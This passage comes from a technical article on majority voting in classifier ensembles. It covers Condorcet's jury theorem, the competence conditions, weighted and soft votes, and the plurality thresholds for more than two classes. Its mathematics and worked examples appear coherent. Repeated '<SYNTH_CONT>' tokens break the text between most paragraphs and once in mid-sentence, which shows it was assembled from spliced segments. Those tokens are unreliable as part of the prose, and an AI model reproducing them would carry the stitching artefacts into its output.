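The accuracy of a very large vote depends on the share of examples on which members are right more often than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same limit for juries. A very large jury is right in the cases where the evidence points towards the truth, plus half of the cases where it points neither way. The table also shows that the accuracy of a small ensemble can be a poor guide to that of a large one, since three members do better than one in the first case and slightly worse in the second.

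The earlier example of asking one language model the same question many times has this structure, because the model's chance of answering correctly varies from question to question.

Moving the cut-off is only a partial remedy. If each class contains equal numbers of easy and hard examples in the first case, about 90% of the members vote positive on easy positive examples and 40% on hard positive ones. About 10% vote positive on easy negative examples and 60% on hard negative ones. No single cut-off separates the classes, because hard negative examples get more positive votes than hard positive ones. A cut-off at a quarter of the votes labels every positive example correctly and half of the negative ones. This raises accuracy from 50% to 75%, but all of the ensemble's errors are now on negative examples.

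The encyclopedia describes this kind of variation as a dilemma for anyone applying Condorcet's theorem. Voters who share misleading evidence tend to be wrong together, so their errors look independent only after one fixes everything they share, such as the particular case and its evidence. But some cases are misleading, so there is no reason to expect every voter to be right more than half of the time on a fixed case. The theorem requires both independence, which is most plausible within a single case, and an accuracy above one half, which is most plausible as an average over many cases.

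### How much worse than its average member a vote can be

There is a limit to the damage. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the members are wrong, so each example that the vote gets wrong adds at least one half to the total of W. If the vote errs on 10% of the examples, the mean of W is at least 5%. In general

error rate of the vote ≤ 2 × error rate of the average member

The argument applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its mean is known. It does not assume independence and works for any number of classes, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows. In *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024), Kim, Theisen and colleagues trace the bound to a 1998 paper by David McAllester.

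The limit is a little tighter for small ensembles. With two classes and three members, a wrong vote means at least two members are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most 1.5 times the average. The factor is 1.67 for five members and 1.98 for 101. The earlier case of three members that are each right on a separate third of the examples reaches the 1.5 limit, since the average error rate is two thirds and the vote is always wrong.

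Theisen and colleagues give a construction with accurate members in which the vote's error rate can be made as close as one likes to twice the members' average. For example, suppose 50 of 101 members are perfect, and the other 51 are all wrong on the same 10% of the examples and right on the rest. The average error rate is 10% × 51/101, or about 5.05%, but the vote's error rate is 10% because the 51 form a majority. A high average accuracy, here about 95%, therefore does not ensure that the vote is at least as accurate as its average member.

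A similar bound limits how much voting can help. With two classes, the vote is right only when at least half of the members are right, so its accuracy is at most twice their average accuracy. Members that average 45% could therefore form a vote that is right up to 90% of the time.

At the other extreme, a vote can be perfect even though all of its members make mistakes. For example, if three members are each wrong on a separate third of the examples, the vote is always right because W is one third everywhere. If we know only that the average accuracy is 65%, we can conclude only that the vote's accuracy is between 30% and 100%.

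### Competence, a condition that rules out a loss

The bad cases have something in common. In each of them the vote loses many examples narrowly, with W just above one half, and wins few examples that narrowly. A narrow loss is the worst outcome for a vote because it overrules almost half of the members when they are right. Theisen and colleagues turned this observation into a condition that they call competence. Writing P for the share of examples, they call an ensemble competent if, for every t from 0 to ½,

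P(t ≤ W < ½) ≥ P(½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

The left side is the share of examples that the ensemble gets right by at most a given margin, and the right side is the share it gets wrong by at most that margin. At t = 0.4, for instance, the share of examples on which at least 40% but less than half of the members are wrong must be at least as large as the share on which 50% to 60% are wrong. The same must be true at every other margin, up to the widest, t = 0, where the condition compares all the examples the ensemble gets right with all those it gets wrong.

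Theisen and colleagues prove that a competent ensemble's vote is never less accurate than its average member. The proof has three steps.

1. The vote can be wrong only where W is at least one half, so its error rate is at most P(W ≥ ½). It is enough to show that this share does not exceed the mean of W.
2. Compare what each example adds to the two quantities. A won example adds W to the average member's error and nothing to P(W ≥ ½). A lost example adds W to the first and 1 to the second, a shortfall of 1 − W. The average member's error is therefore at least P(W ≥ ½) if the total of W over won examples is at least as large as the total of 1 − W over lost examples.
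3. Competence guarantees this. For any level t, the left side of the condition is the share of examples that are won and have W of at least t. The right side is the share that are lost and have 1 − W of at least t. The first quantity reaches every level at least as often as the second, so its total is at least as large.

Nothing in the proof requires independent errors, equal accuracy or two classes.

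With five members, the second step consists of counting dissenting votes. A three-to-two win has two wrong dissenters and a three-to-two loss has two right ones, so across the two examples the average member and the vote both have an error rate of 50%. Competence ensures that every lost example can be paired with a won example that has at least as many dissenters. A four-to-one loss can be paired with a four-to-one or three-to-two win, but a three-to-two loss can be paired only with a three-to-two win.

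This makes the condition stricter than necessary. Suppose that five members lose 5% of the examples by three to two and win the other 95% by four to one. The ensemble is not competent, because it has no three-to-two wins to set against its three-to-two losses. Yet the average member errs on 22% of the examples and the vote on only 5%. The condition does not take into account that many wide wins can make up for a few narrow losses.

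An odd-sized group of independent members with equal accuracy p is competent exactly when p is at least one half, so the competence condition agrees with Condorcet's threshold where his theorem applies. The large spam vote described earlier, with W near 0.55 on spam and near 0.05 on genuine mail, is not competent. The large ensemble that is right on 50% of examples while its members average 65% is not competent either.

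The large ensemble whose members average 45% is competent, because W is near 0.45 on three quarters of the examples. The three-member version is not, because exactly two members are wrong on 33.2% of the examples and exactly one is wrong on only 32.1%. Changing an ensemble's size can therefore change whether it is competent.

The guarantee concerns only the average member. The three members from the first section, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, form a competent ensemble. Their vote is right by two votes to one on 46.8% of the examples and wrong by the same margin on 19.2%, yet it is less accurate than the best member.

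An ensemble can be competent even when some questions are harder than others. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents each language model's performance on a question as the sum of a part shared by the whole panel and a part specific to that model. Both parts are normally distributed, and a model errs when the sum falls below a threshold. Once the shared part is fixed, the models' errors are independent, so the majority vote of a very large panel fails on exactly the questions where the shared part makes more than half of the models err.

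With a member accuracy of 70% and a quarter of the variance shared, the formula gives an error rate that levels off at about 15% as models are added, half that of a single model. The condition holds here because the bell curve of difficulty is centred on the side where most models are right, so a narrow correct majority is always more common than an equally narrow wrong one. The condition can fail when a cluster of examples sits just on the wrong side of one half. Theisen and colleagues found such failures to be rare and small in the trained ensembles they checked.

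Theisen and colleagues describe competence as the first condition of its kind, to the best of their knowledge, but jury theory already had a similar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "tendency to competence" and credits it to Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann. It requires that, for every distance from one half, accuracies that far above one half be at least as common among voters as accuracies that far below. For example, an accuracy of 0.55 must be at least as common as 0.45, and 0.85 at least as common as 0.15.

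If the votes are also independent within each case, then among groups with an odd number of voters, larger ones are never less accurate than smaller ones. Adding two members changes the group's accuracy by an amount proportional to (2p − 1)[p(1 − p)]ᵐ, so the gain at an accuracy of 0.55 exactly equals the loss at 0.45. If the higher accuracy in each such pair is at least as common as the lower one, the total change cannot be negative. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) summarize the result as large crowds being fallible but better than small groups.

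Their condition is stricter than that of Theisen and colleagues and guarantees more. It compares the examples at each distance from one half separately, so extra examples just above one half cannot make up for a shortage further above it. The ensemble that averages 45% fails the condition because no examples with an accuracy of 0.85 balance those at 0.15, and its accuracy falls from 45.0% to 44.6% at three members before it rises. Competence in the sense of Theisen and colleagues does not determine how accuracy changes as members are added. However, it does not depend on independence, and anyone with labelled examples can check it by counting wrong votes.

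### The correction for ties

As first stated, the condition has a flaw that affects ensembles with an even number of members. At t = ½ the left side covers values of W that are both at least one half and below it. No such values exist, so the left side is zero and the condition requires that W is never exactly one half. In a finite ensemble the same problem appears for t slightly below one half. With four members, W can be 0.25 or 0.5 but nothing between, so no win is narrow enough to offset a two-to-two tie. Kim and colleagues point out that a single tied example with nonzero probability disqualifies an ensemble.

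Their remedy has two parts. The first is a milder condition, semi-competence, which counts an even split among the wins. For every t from 0 up to but not including ½, it requires

P(t ≤ W ≤ ½) ≥ P(½ < W ≤ 1 − t)

The ensemble must also be tie-free, meaning that the right label and one wrong label never receive exactly half of the votes each. A fixed rule that always favours the same member achieves this. Kim and colleagues treat such a rule as a tiny change in the weights of the votes. With two members, one counts for slightly more than half and the other for slightly less. They prove that the vote of an ensemble with both properties is never less accurate than its average member.

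The weights must be adjusted to break ties before the condition is checked. Suppose two members err on 20% and 10% of the examples, never on the same ones, and the first member decides ties. The vote then always matches the first member and errs on 20% of the examples, although the average error rate is 15%. With equal weights, W is never above one half, so the ensemble looks semi-competent. With the adjusted weights, W is slightly above one half on the 20% of examples that the first member gets wrong and slightly below it on the 10% that the second gets wrong. The vote is narrowly wrong more often than it is narrowly right, so the condition correctly fails. If the second member decides ties instead, the condition holds and the vote errs on 10% of the examples.

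Comparing the vote with its average member is simpler if a coin toss breaks ties between two classes. On a tied example, the vote's expected error and the members' average error are both one half, so ties cancel and only the other examples affect the comparison. The correct condition then has strict inequalities at both "½" endpoints.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), which compares votes among language models, counts a tie as a wrong answer. A two-member vote is then right only when both members are right, so it can never be more accurate than the worse member. The study excludes pairs from its headline figures for how often voting beats the best member.

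## When members differ in accuracy

A competent ensemble's vote is at least as accurate as its average member, but it can be less accurate than its best member, as in the group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. With two classes and independent errors, we can calculate exactly how much more accurate than the others the best member must be to beat the vote. As in Condorcet's theorem, this assumes each member has the same accuracy on every example, but the accuracies now differ between members.

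### Three unequal members

Let the three accuracies be p₁, p₂ and p₃. Members 1 and 2 are both right with probability p₁p₂, and member 3's vote then makes no difference. They disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁), which simplifies to p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂, and member 3 then has the deciding vote. Therefore

accuracy of the vote = p₁p₂ + p₃(p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂)

If members 1 and 2 have an accuracy of 0.6, member 3 has 0.8, and their errors are independent, the majority vote has an accuracy of 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.744. That is 7.7 points above the average member's 66.7% and 5.6 points below the best member's 80%.

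The vote departs from member 3's label only when the other two both disagree with it. They correct it on 0.2 × 0.36 = 7.2% of the examples and wrongly outvote it on 0.8 × 0.16 = 12.8%. In general, the vote is more accurate than member 3 when

(1 − p₃)p₁p₂ > p₃(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Dividing both sides by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) gives

p₃/(1 − p₃) < p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂)

A member with accuracy p has odds p/(1 − p) of being right. At an accuracy of 0.8, it is right four times for each time it is wrong, so its odds are 4. A three-member vote beats its best member exactly when that member's odds are lower than the product of the other two members' odds. Two members with an accuracy of 0.6 have odds of 1.5 each, and their product, 2.25, corresponds to an accuracy of 2.25/3.25, or 69.2%. A third member more accurate than that does better alone than the vote does.

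| Accuracy of each of the other two | Accuracy above which the best member does better alone |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.520 |
| 0.55 | 0.599 |
| 0.6 | 0.692 |
| 0.7 | 0.845 |
| 0.8 | 0.941 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 |

When members' accuracies are close to one half, their leads over one half roughly add up, so two members that are each five points above it can help a third that is up to about ten points above it. Even small differences in accuracy can therefore make a vote among weak classifiers worse than its best member. For example, a member at 0.53 does better alone than in a vote with two members at 0.51.

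The comparison is more complicated in larger groups, but a similar condition covers adding members in pairs. In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove that adding two members to an odd-sized group whose members all have accuracies above one half improves the vote whenever the product of the newcomers' odds exceeds the odds of every existing member. The newcomers can be less accurate than every existing member. In their example, the existing members all have an accuracy of 70% and the new ones have 60% and 65%. The product of the newcomers' odds is 2.79 and each existing member's odds are 2.33, so the vote improves whatever the group's size. With three existing members, the vote's accuracy rises from 78.4% to 79.6%, while the members' average accuracy falls from 70% to 67%.

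The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adding two members with accuracy 0.65 to the group with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 raises the vote's accuracy from 79.2% to 81.6%, although the product of their odds, 3.4, is far below the strong member's odds of 9. Adding two at 0.6 instead lowers it to 78.6%. If members err independently, enough weak members can always match a strong one, but it takes about 40 members at 0.6 to match one at 0.9.

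### What the average accuracy guarantees

When members are unequal, an average accuracy above one half does not even guarantee that the vote beats the average member. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give an example with three members whose accuracies are 1, 0.28 and 0.28. Their average is 0.52, but the vote fails whenever both weak members are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.72², or about 0.482. The same can happen without a perfect member. Accuracies of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.3 average 0.517, but the vote's accuracy is 0.489.

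A majority vote can also be right more than half the time when its members' average accuracy is below one half. Three independent members with accuracies of 72%, 72% and 0% average 48%, but their vote is right 51.8% of the time because the member that is always wrong affects the result only when the other two disagree.

All of these groups contain members below one half. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, prove that if every member's accuracy is at least one half, the vote is at least as accurate as the average member. Their argument starts with an equal group and shows that making its members unequal, without changing the average, cannot hurt:

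1. Take two members and transfer some accuracy from the weaker to the stronger. The chance that both are right falls, and the chance that both are wrong falls by exactly the same amount.
2. The pair changes the result only if the rest of the group is losing by one vote and both are right, or if the rest is winning by one vote and both are wrong.
3. When everyone else is at or above one half, one-vote wins are at least as common as one-vote losses. The vote therefore gains at least as much from the pair being wrong together less often as it loses from the pair being right together less often.

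An unequal group is thus at least as accurate as an equal group with the same average, and Condorcet's theorem already covers the equal group. Three members with an accuracy of two thirds each vote correctly 74.1% of the time. Members with accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same average and vote correctly 74.4% of the time, only 0.3 points more. Feld and Grofman also prove that under the same condition the vote is at least as accurate as the median member, but neither result guarantees that it is as accurate as the best member.

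If some members may be below one half, a higher average can make up for them. Kanazawa (1998), in *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, reports a result that Philip Boland published in 1989 using an earlier theorem by Wassily Hoeffding. It guarantees that a vote of n independent members, with n odd, beats their average if that average exceeds

½ + 1/(2n)

The expected number of correct votes reaches a majority when the members' average accuracy is 66.7% for three members, 60% for five and 50.5% for 101. According to Kanazawa, at or above this average, a group whose members differ in accuracy is at least as accurate as a group of equally accurate members with the same average, even when some members are below one half.

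Boland's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Owen and colleagues work out which combination of member accuracies gives the least accurate vote for a fixed average. With three members and an average between one third and 62.5%, the worst combination is one perfect member and two equally accurate ones. If those two have accuracy q, the vote's accuracy is 1 − (1 − q)² and the average is (1 + 2q)/3, so the vote is less accurate than the average only when q is below one third, which means an average below 55.6%. Above 62.5%, the worst combination is three equally accurate members, whose vote beats the average. A three-member vote is therefore at least as accurate as its average member whenever the average is 55.6% or higher, a threshold about 11 percentage points lower than Boland's.

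Owen and colleagues prove that if the members' average accuracy stays at a fixed level above one half, the vote's accuracy tends to 1 as the group grows, however the individual accuracies vary. If the average stays at a fixed level below one half, the vote's accuracy tends to 0. If the average is exactly one half, the limit depends on the mix of individual accuracies and can lie anywhere between about 39% and 61%.

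An average that merely exceeds one half at every size is not enough, because it may approach one half as weaker members join. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, give the exact condition. Provided that a fixed share of the members stays clear of both 0 and 1, the vote's accuracy tends to 1 if and only if

(average accuracy − ½) × √n

grows without limit. The number of right votes varies randomly by an amount proportional to √n, so the expected surplus over half of the votes must grow faster than that.

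Adding members can make the vote less accurate even when every member is better than a coin toss. Suppose the first member's accuracy is ½ + ⅓, the second's is ½ + ¼, the third's is ½ + ⅕, and so on. The vote is right about 86% of the time with nine members, 77% with 101 and 57% with 10,001. If the members' leads over one half shrink slowly enough, however, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as members are added. Berend and Paroush show that this happens when member i's lead is 1/iʰ and h is below ½.

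### Weighting the votes

A plain vote fails in these cases because it counts a strong member and a weak one equally. If the accuracies are known, there is a better rule. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and each member is equally accurate on both. A vote for "spam" from a member with accuracy p multiplies the odds that the message is spam by p/(1 − p), and a vote for "genuine" divides them by the same factor. When errors are independent, these factors simply multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the more probable label is the one whose voters have the larger total weight, where each member's weight is

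w = ln[p/(1 − p)]

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present this weighting rule as the most accurate possible for a group with independent errors. Shapley had proved the result in 1979, and Nitzan and Paroush published a proof in 1982. The boosting method AdaBoost uses weights of the same form.

| Member accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight | Weight in units of a 0.6 member |
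|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 11.3 |

A member with accuracy one half gets no weight because its vote is equally likely whichever class is correct, so it leaves the odds unchanged. In an unweighted vote, adding two such members to three members at 0.6 lowers the accuracy from 64.8% to 61.2%, because the added members are as likely to overturn a narrow win as a narrow loss, and narrow wins are more common. A member below one half gets a negative weight, which has the same effect as counting its vote for the opposite label.

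For a five-member group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, Shapley and Grofman compare three rules. The best member alone is right 90% of the time, a plain vote 87.7% and the weighted vote 92.7%. The three weaker members have a combined weight of 1.22, less than one strong member's 2.20, so the two strong members decide whenever they agree. When they disagree, their weights cancel and the other three break the tie, which is how the weighted vote beats the best member alone.

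A correctly weighted vote is at least as accurate as the best member, because it is the most accurate way to combine the votes, and following the best member is one way to combine them. Sometimes the two are the same. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the first member's weight of 1.39 exceeds the others' combined 0.81, so the weighted vote always returns the first member's label. The odds condition for three members is the same comparison without the logarithms. With three members above one half, the best rule is therefore either a plain vote or the best member alone.

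A small change in one member's accuracy can change which rule is best for the group. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three members have accuracies of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7. The group does best by following the third member, who is right 70% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a plain vote. If the first member's accuracy rises to 0.65, a plain vote becomes the best rule, with an accuracy of 71.9%.

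If one class is more common, Shapley and Grofman keep the formula's weights but require a larger weighted majority for the rarer class. If a member is more accurate on one class than on the other, its two votes carry different weights, as in the spam filter where a vote for "spam" counted about four times as much as a vote for "genuine". *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (Nagananda, Varshney and Varshney, 2026) applies the same reasoning to several laboratories that each recommend an experiment. Its rule takes into account how often each laboratory gives each recommendation when a particular experiment is the best, and how serious each wrong choice would be. A plain vote is the best rule only under restrictive symmetry conditions, and one well-informed laboratory may rightly outweigh several poorly informed ones.

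### What the weights cost

Setting the weights requires estimating each member's accuracy on labelled examples that were not used to train the members. Feld and Grofman study equal votes partly because people's accuracies are often unknown and weighting is often impractical. If a member's true accuracy is 0.6, an estimate from 100 examples has a standard error of about 0.05. The correct weight is 0.41, but an estimate one standard error too low gives about 0.2, and one standard error too high gives about 0.6. A member with a true accuracy of 0.55 has roughly a 13% chance of getting fewer than 50 of the 100 right, in which case the formula reverses its votes.

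Errors in estimating a member's accuracy do more damage when the estimate is close to 1. A member with an accuracy of 0.9 has a 12% chance of getting 20 out of 20 examples right, and the log-odds formula would then give it an infinite weight, so the other members' votes would have no effect. A common safeguard is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each member's record, which here reduces the weight to ln 21, or about 3.

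When the members are in fact equally accurate, weighting them by estimated accuracy can only make the vote worse. A plain vote of three independent members, each with accuracy 0.65, is right 71.8% of the time. Suppose they get 30, 24 and 24 of 40 test examples right, which could easily happen by chance. Their estimated accuracies are then 0.75, 0.6 and 0.6, and the first member outweighs the other two combined. The ensemble always follows that member, so its accuracy drops to 65%.

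The weights do not have to be precise, because many different sets of weights lead to the same decisions. In Shapley and Grofman's five-member group, weights of one third for each strong member and one ninth for each weak one work as well as the exact values, and so do 0.47 and 0.02. Estimation errors matter only when they change which groups of members can outvote the rest.

In some groups, even the exact weights lead to the same decisions as a plain vote. In Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's example, five members have accuracies of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6. The three smallest weights add up to 1.87 and the two largest to 1.69, so any three members outvote the other two. The weighted vote and the plain vote are both right 79.6% of the time, compared with 70% for the best member.

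Islam and Ali (2025), in *Ensemble Learning for Healthcare*, found no consistent advantage in weighting the votes. They trained nine kinds of classifier in 50 configurations to predict people's body-weight category, then combined the best three by plain vote, weighted vote and stacking. On a dataset with four categories, the weighted vote tied with stacking at 92.0% and beat the plain vote. On another with seven categories, the weighted vote came last, while stacking scored 99.0% and the plain vote 98.2%. These last two figures are consistent with a test set of 492 records. If so, stacking was right on only four more records than the plain vote, and differences this small could easily change with another sample.

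Choosing members of similar accuracy, as Islam and Ali did by keeping the top three, removes much of the reason to weight their votes. Equal voting is a more serious problem when one member is far more accurate than the rest, and some panels of language models are less accurate than their best member.

### What a hard vote discards

A member's weight reflects its overall reliability, not its confidence about a particular example. A soft vote uses that confidence, so it can return a different label from a hard vote. Suppose three members estimate the probability that a message is spam as 0.95, 0.45 and 0.4. The hard vote returns "genuine" by two to one, but the average probability is 0.6, so the soft vote returns "spam".

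If the scores are well calibrated, the classes equally common and the members' evidence independent, the soft vote gives the better answer. The first member's odds of 19 to 1 for spam outweigh the combined odds of 1.22 × 1.5 = 1.83 against it, leaving odds of about 10 to 1 that the message is spam. The average of 0.6 gives the right label but understates the strength of the evidence. Adding the log-odds of the scores, as with the weights, would give the correct probability.

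The discarded information can be worth a lot. Suppose that each of three members sees half of the examples clearly and the other half not at all, and that which half it is varies independently between members. A member is right 90% of the time when it sees clearly, and it reports a score of 0.9. Otherwise it guesses, is right half the time, and reports 0.5. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so a hard vote of three scores 78.4%. A soft vote in effect ignores the members that are guessing:

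- with one or two members seeing clearly, which happens on three quarters of the examples, it is right 90% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties
- with all three seeing clearly, on one eighth of the examples, it is right 97.2% of the time
- with none seeing clearly, on the remaining eighth, it is right half the time

The total is 85.9%, 7.5 points higher than the hard vote with the same members. Log-odds weights would not close the gap, because all three members have the same overall accuracy and would get the same weight.

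The soft vote's advantage can disappear when the scores are wrong. Suppose one member with an accuracy of 0.6 gives every label it chooses a score of 0.99, while two members with an accuracy of 0.7 correctly report 0.7. Even when both better members disagree with the overconfident one, its label has the higher average, (0.99 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.53. The soft vote therefore always returns the overconfident member's label and is right 60% of the time, less often than either of the others alone, while the hard vote is right 74.2% of the time. Adding log-odds instead of averaging would not help, since a score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6 and two scores of 0.7 add up to only 1.7.

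This overconfidence can be detected with labelled examples, because only 60% of the labels that the member scores at 0.99 are correct. Replacing its scores with 0.6 corrects the overconfidence, and the soft vote then gives the same label as the hard vote on every example.

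## The threshold with more than two classes

With two classes, the right label needs more than half of the votes to win. With K > 2 classes, the wrong votes can split among several labels, so two votes of five can be enough, as in the first section's example. An absolute majority still guarantees a win, because no other label can match it.

### The likeliest vote wins

Suppose that errors are independent and that, whenever a photograph shows a wolf, each member votes "wolf" with probability 0.4, "dog" with 0.3 and "fox" with 0.3. As the ensemble grows, each label's share of the votes approaches its probability, so "wolf" gets about 40% and wins. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, prove more generally that if each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, the plurality's chance of being right tends to 1 as the number of voters grows. Braha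 and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, add that the chance tends to 0 if some wrong option is more likely than the right one, and to 1/r if the right option is one of r options tied for most likely. With two classes, the most likely vote is the one with probability above one half, so Condorcet's threshold is a special case.

List and Goodin also prove that, under the same condition, the right option is more likely to win than any other option at every group size, though it may still be unlikely to win. If each person votes for the right option with probability 0.34 and for each of two wrong options with probability 0.33, the right option is the sole winner in only 26.8% of votes among 11 people and 48.9% among 1,001. With probabilities of 0.4 for the right option and 0.35 and 0.25 for the wrong ones, it wins 60.5% of the time among 51 people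 and 96.5% among 1,001.

The condition has to hold separately for each true class. *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu, 2023) shows that when the classes are equally common, a very large ensemble's accuracy approaches the share of classes for which the right label is the most likely vote. Suppose members label 90% of dogs and 90% of foxes correctly, with the remaining votes split evenly between the other two labels, but label wolves "wolf" 40% of the time, "dog" 55% and "fox" 5%. The members' average accuracy is 73.3%, but a very large ensemble gets nearly every dog and fox right and nearly every wolf wrong, so its accuracy is about 66.7%.

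As with the spam filter, a different cut-off solves the problem. About 40% of the members vote "wolf" when the animal is a wolf and about 5% when it is not, so answering "wolf" whenever at least a quarter of them do would get all three classes right.

### Where 1/K comes from

Many accounts give the K-class threshold as 1/K, the accuracy of a random guess. This is correct if errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. Each of the K − 1 wrong labels then has probability (1 − p)/(K − 1), and the right label is the likeliest vote when

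p > (1 − p)/(K − 1)

Multiplying out gives (K − 1)p > 1 − p, or p > 1/K. With ten classes, a sufficiently large vote then beats its members even if each is right only 11% of the time.

If a member's accuracy is below 1/K, the wrong labels have an average probability above 1/K, so at least one is more likely than the right label and a large vote fails. Above one half, no wrong label can be as likely as the right one. Between 1/K and one half, which is 1% to 50% with 100 classes, the result depends on how the errors are spread across the wrong labels. If they are uneven, a member can still choose one wrong label more often than the right one, as with the wolves above.

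Three members and three classes are enough to show the difference. Let p be the probability of the right label and a and b those of the two wrong ones. The vote is right if at least two members are right, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. If all three members choose different labels, which has probability 6pab, a random tie-break picks the right one a third of the time. So

accuracy of the vote = 3p² − 2p³ + 2pab

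For probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 this is 0.352 + 0.072 = 42.4%, a gain of 2.4 points over one member. For 0.4, 0.55 and 0.05 it is 0.352 + 0.022 = 37.4%, a loss of 2.6 points. Member accuracy is 40% in both cases, above the one third that guessing would give. Subtracting p gives the gain in general:

p[(2p − 1)(1 − p) + 2ab]

Without the term 2ab, this is the two-class formula, which is negative whenever p is below one half. The third class helps by adding 2ab, which is largest when the errors split evenly between the two wrong labels and zero when they all go to one.

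The table adds a case between the two, again with random tie-breaking. The figures for 101 members come from a normal approximation.

| Probabilities (right, wrong, wrong) | 1 member | 3 members | 5 members | 101 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 40.0% | 42.4% | 44.7% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 40.0% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 29% | 0% |
| 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 40.0% | 37.4% | 35.7% | 6% | 0% |

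In the middle row, accuracy improves at first and then falls sharply as members are added. The least likely label wins the vote less often than a single member chooses it, and in a small ensemble both other labels gain as a result. In a large ensemble, the leading wrong label wins nearly every vote because of its five-point lead over the correct one. The plurality condition therefore applies to large ensembles, and an ensemble of three or five can improve without meeting it. Someone who saw an improvement with five such members and scaled up to 101 would end up with a much worse classifier.

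If members differ, whether a large ensemble is right depends on the right label's average lead over each wrong one, as Aeeneh and colleagues show for ensembles that mix several kinds of member in fixed proportions. Suppose that, when shown a wolf, half of the members vote for the right label with probability 0.4 and for the two wrong labels with probabilities 0.55 and 0.05, while the other half vote with probabilities 0.4, 0.05 and 0.55. A large ensemble of either kind alone would almost always be wrong on wolves. A large ensemble with equal numbers of both would almost always be right, because the average probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, although no member has become more accurate. By contrast, when language models choose the same wrong option, adding more of them doesn't remove its lead.

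### Checking a published 1/K theorem

In *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024) extend Condorcet's theorem to K classes with a threshold of 1/K. They make four assumptions: the members are identically distributed, each is right with probability above 1/K, each chooses every wrong label with the same probability, which must be below 1/K, and the members vote independently. The example with probabilities 0.4, 0.55 and 0.05 violates the third assumption because the two wrong labels have different probabilities and one exceeds 1/3. It is therefore a counterexample to the simpler claim that accuracy above 1/K is enough, but not to the theorem.

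Lefort and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, only the two-class theorem had been proved before. List and Goodin, whom they cite, had proved a more general result in 2001, which doesn't require errors to be spread evenly over the wrong classes. Lefort and colleagues' proof also contains a mistake. They number the classes from 1 to K, with K the right one, and treat the vote as correct exactly when the average of the chosen numbers exceeds (K + 1)/2. This assumes that all wrong classes receive equally many votes, but equal probabilities make the counts equal only on average. With three classes, if three voters choose classes 3, 2 and 2, the average is 2.33, above the cut-off of 2, yet the wrong class, 2, wins. Their result for large ensembles is still true under their conditions, because it follows from List and Goodin's.

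Contrary to a further corollary, a vote can beat its best member even when the members are not independent. Independence belongs to a set of conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. The three members described earlier are not independent, since each is wrong on a separate third of the examples, yet their vote is perfect.

Lefort and colleagues tested voting on financial headlines from 2010 to 2024, which an algorithm had labelled positive, negative or indecisive according to how markets moved the next day. Three language models fine-tuned on these headlines had average recalls of 0.53, 0.51 and 0.52, which are roughly their accuracies because the classes were balanced. Three independent members with accuracies of 0.52 and evenly spread errors would vote correctly 59% of the time. The actual vote's recall was 0.01 lower than the best model's, and its F1 score was the same.

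The researchers reasonably conclude that the models are not independent, but they also take the result as a sign that large language models reason poorly about such headlines. The labels offer a simpler explanation. Many headlines contain little information about the next day's market, so every model will do badly on them, however well it reasons.

### How quickly a plurality improves

With two classes, the binomial formula gives the vote's accuracy directly. With more classes, the calculation must track several vote counts that depend on each other, because every vote for one label is a vote the others don't get. Cornelio, Donini and colleagues (2019) point out in *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)* that an earlier formula by Mu and colleagues is wrong because it treats the right label's count as independent of the highest count among the wrong labels.

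Their own formula has a different problem. It gives every wrong label the weight 1 − p, when the wrong labels should share that weight. For three members with an accuracy of 0.8 and four classes, their worked example gives 0.963. A direct count gives 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896 for outright wins, and random tie-breaking raises this to 0.917. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the formula is correct.

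Aeeneh and colleagues avoid the dependence by replacing the vote counts with independent random counts, at the cost of a factor of two in the result. If a label has probability p and a less likely one has probability q, the chance that the first fails to get more votes than the second among M members is at most

2 × exp[−M(√p − √q)²]

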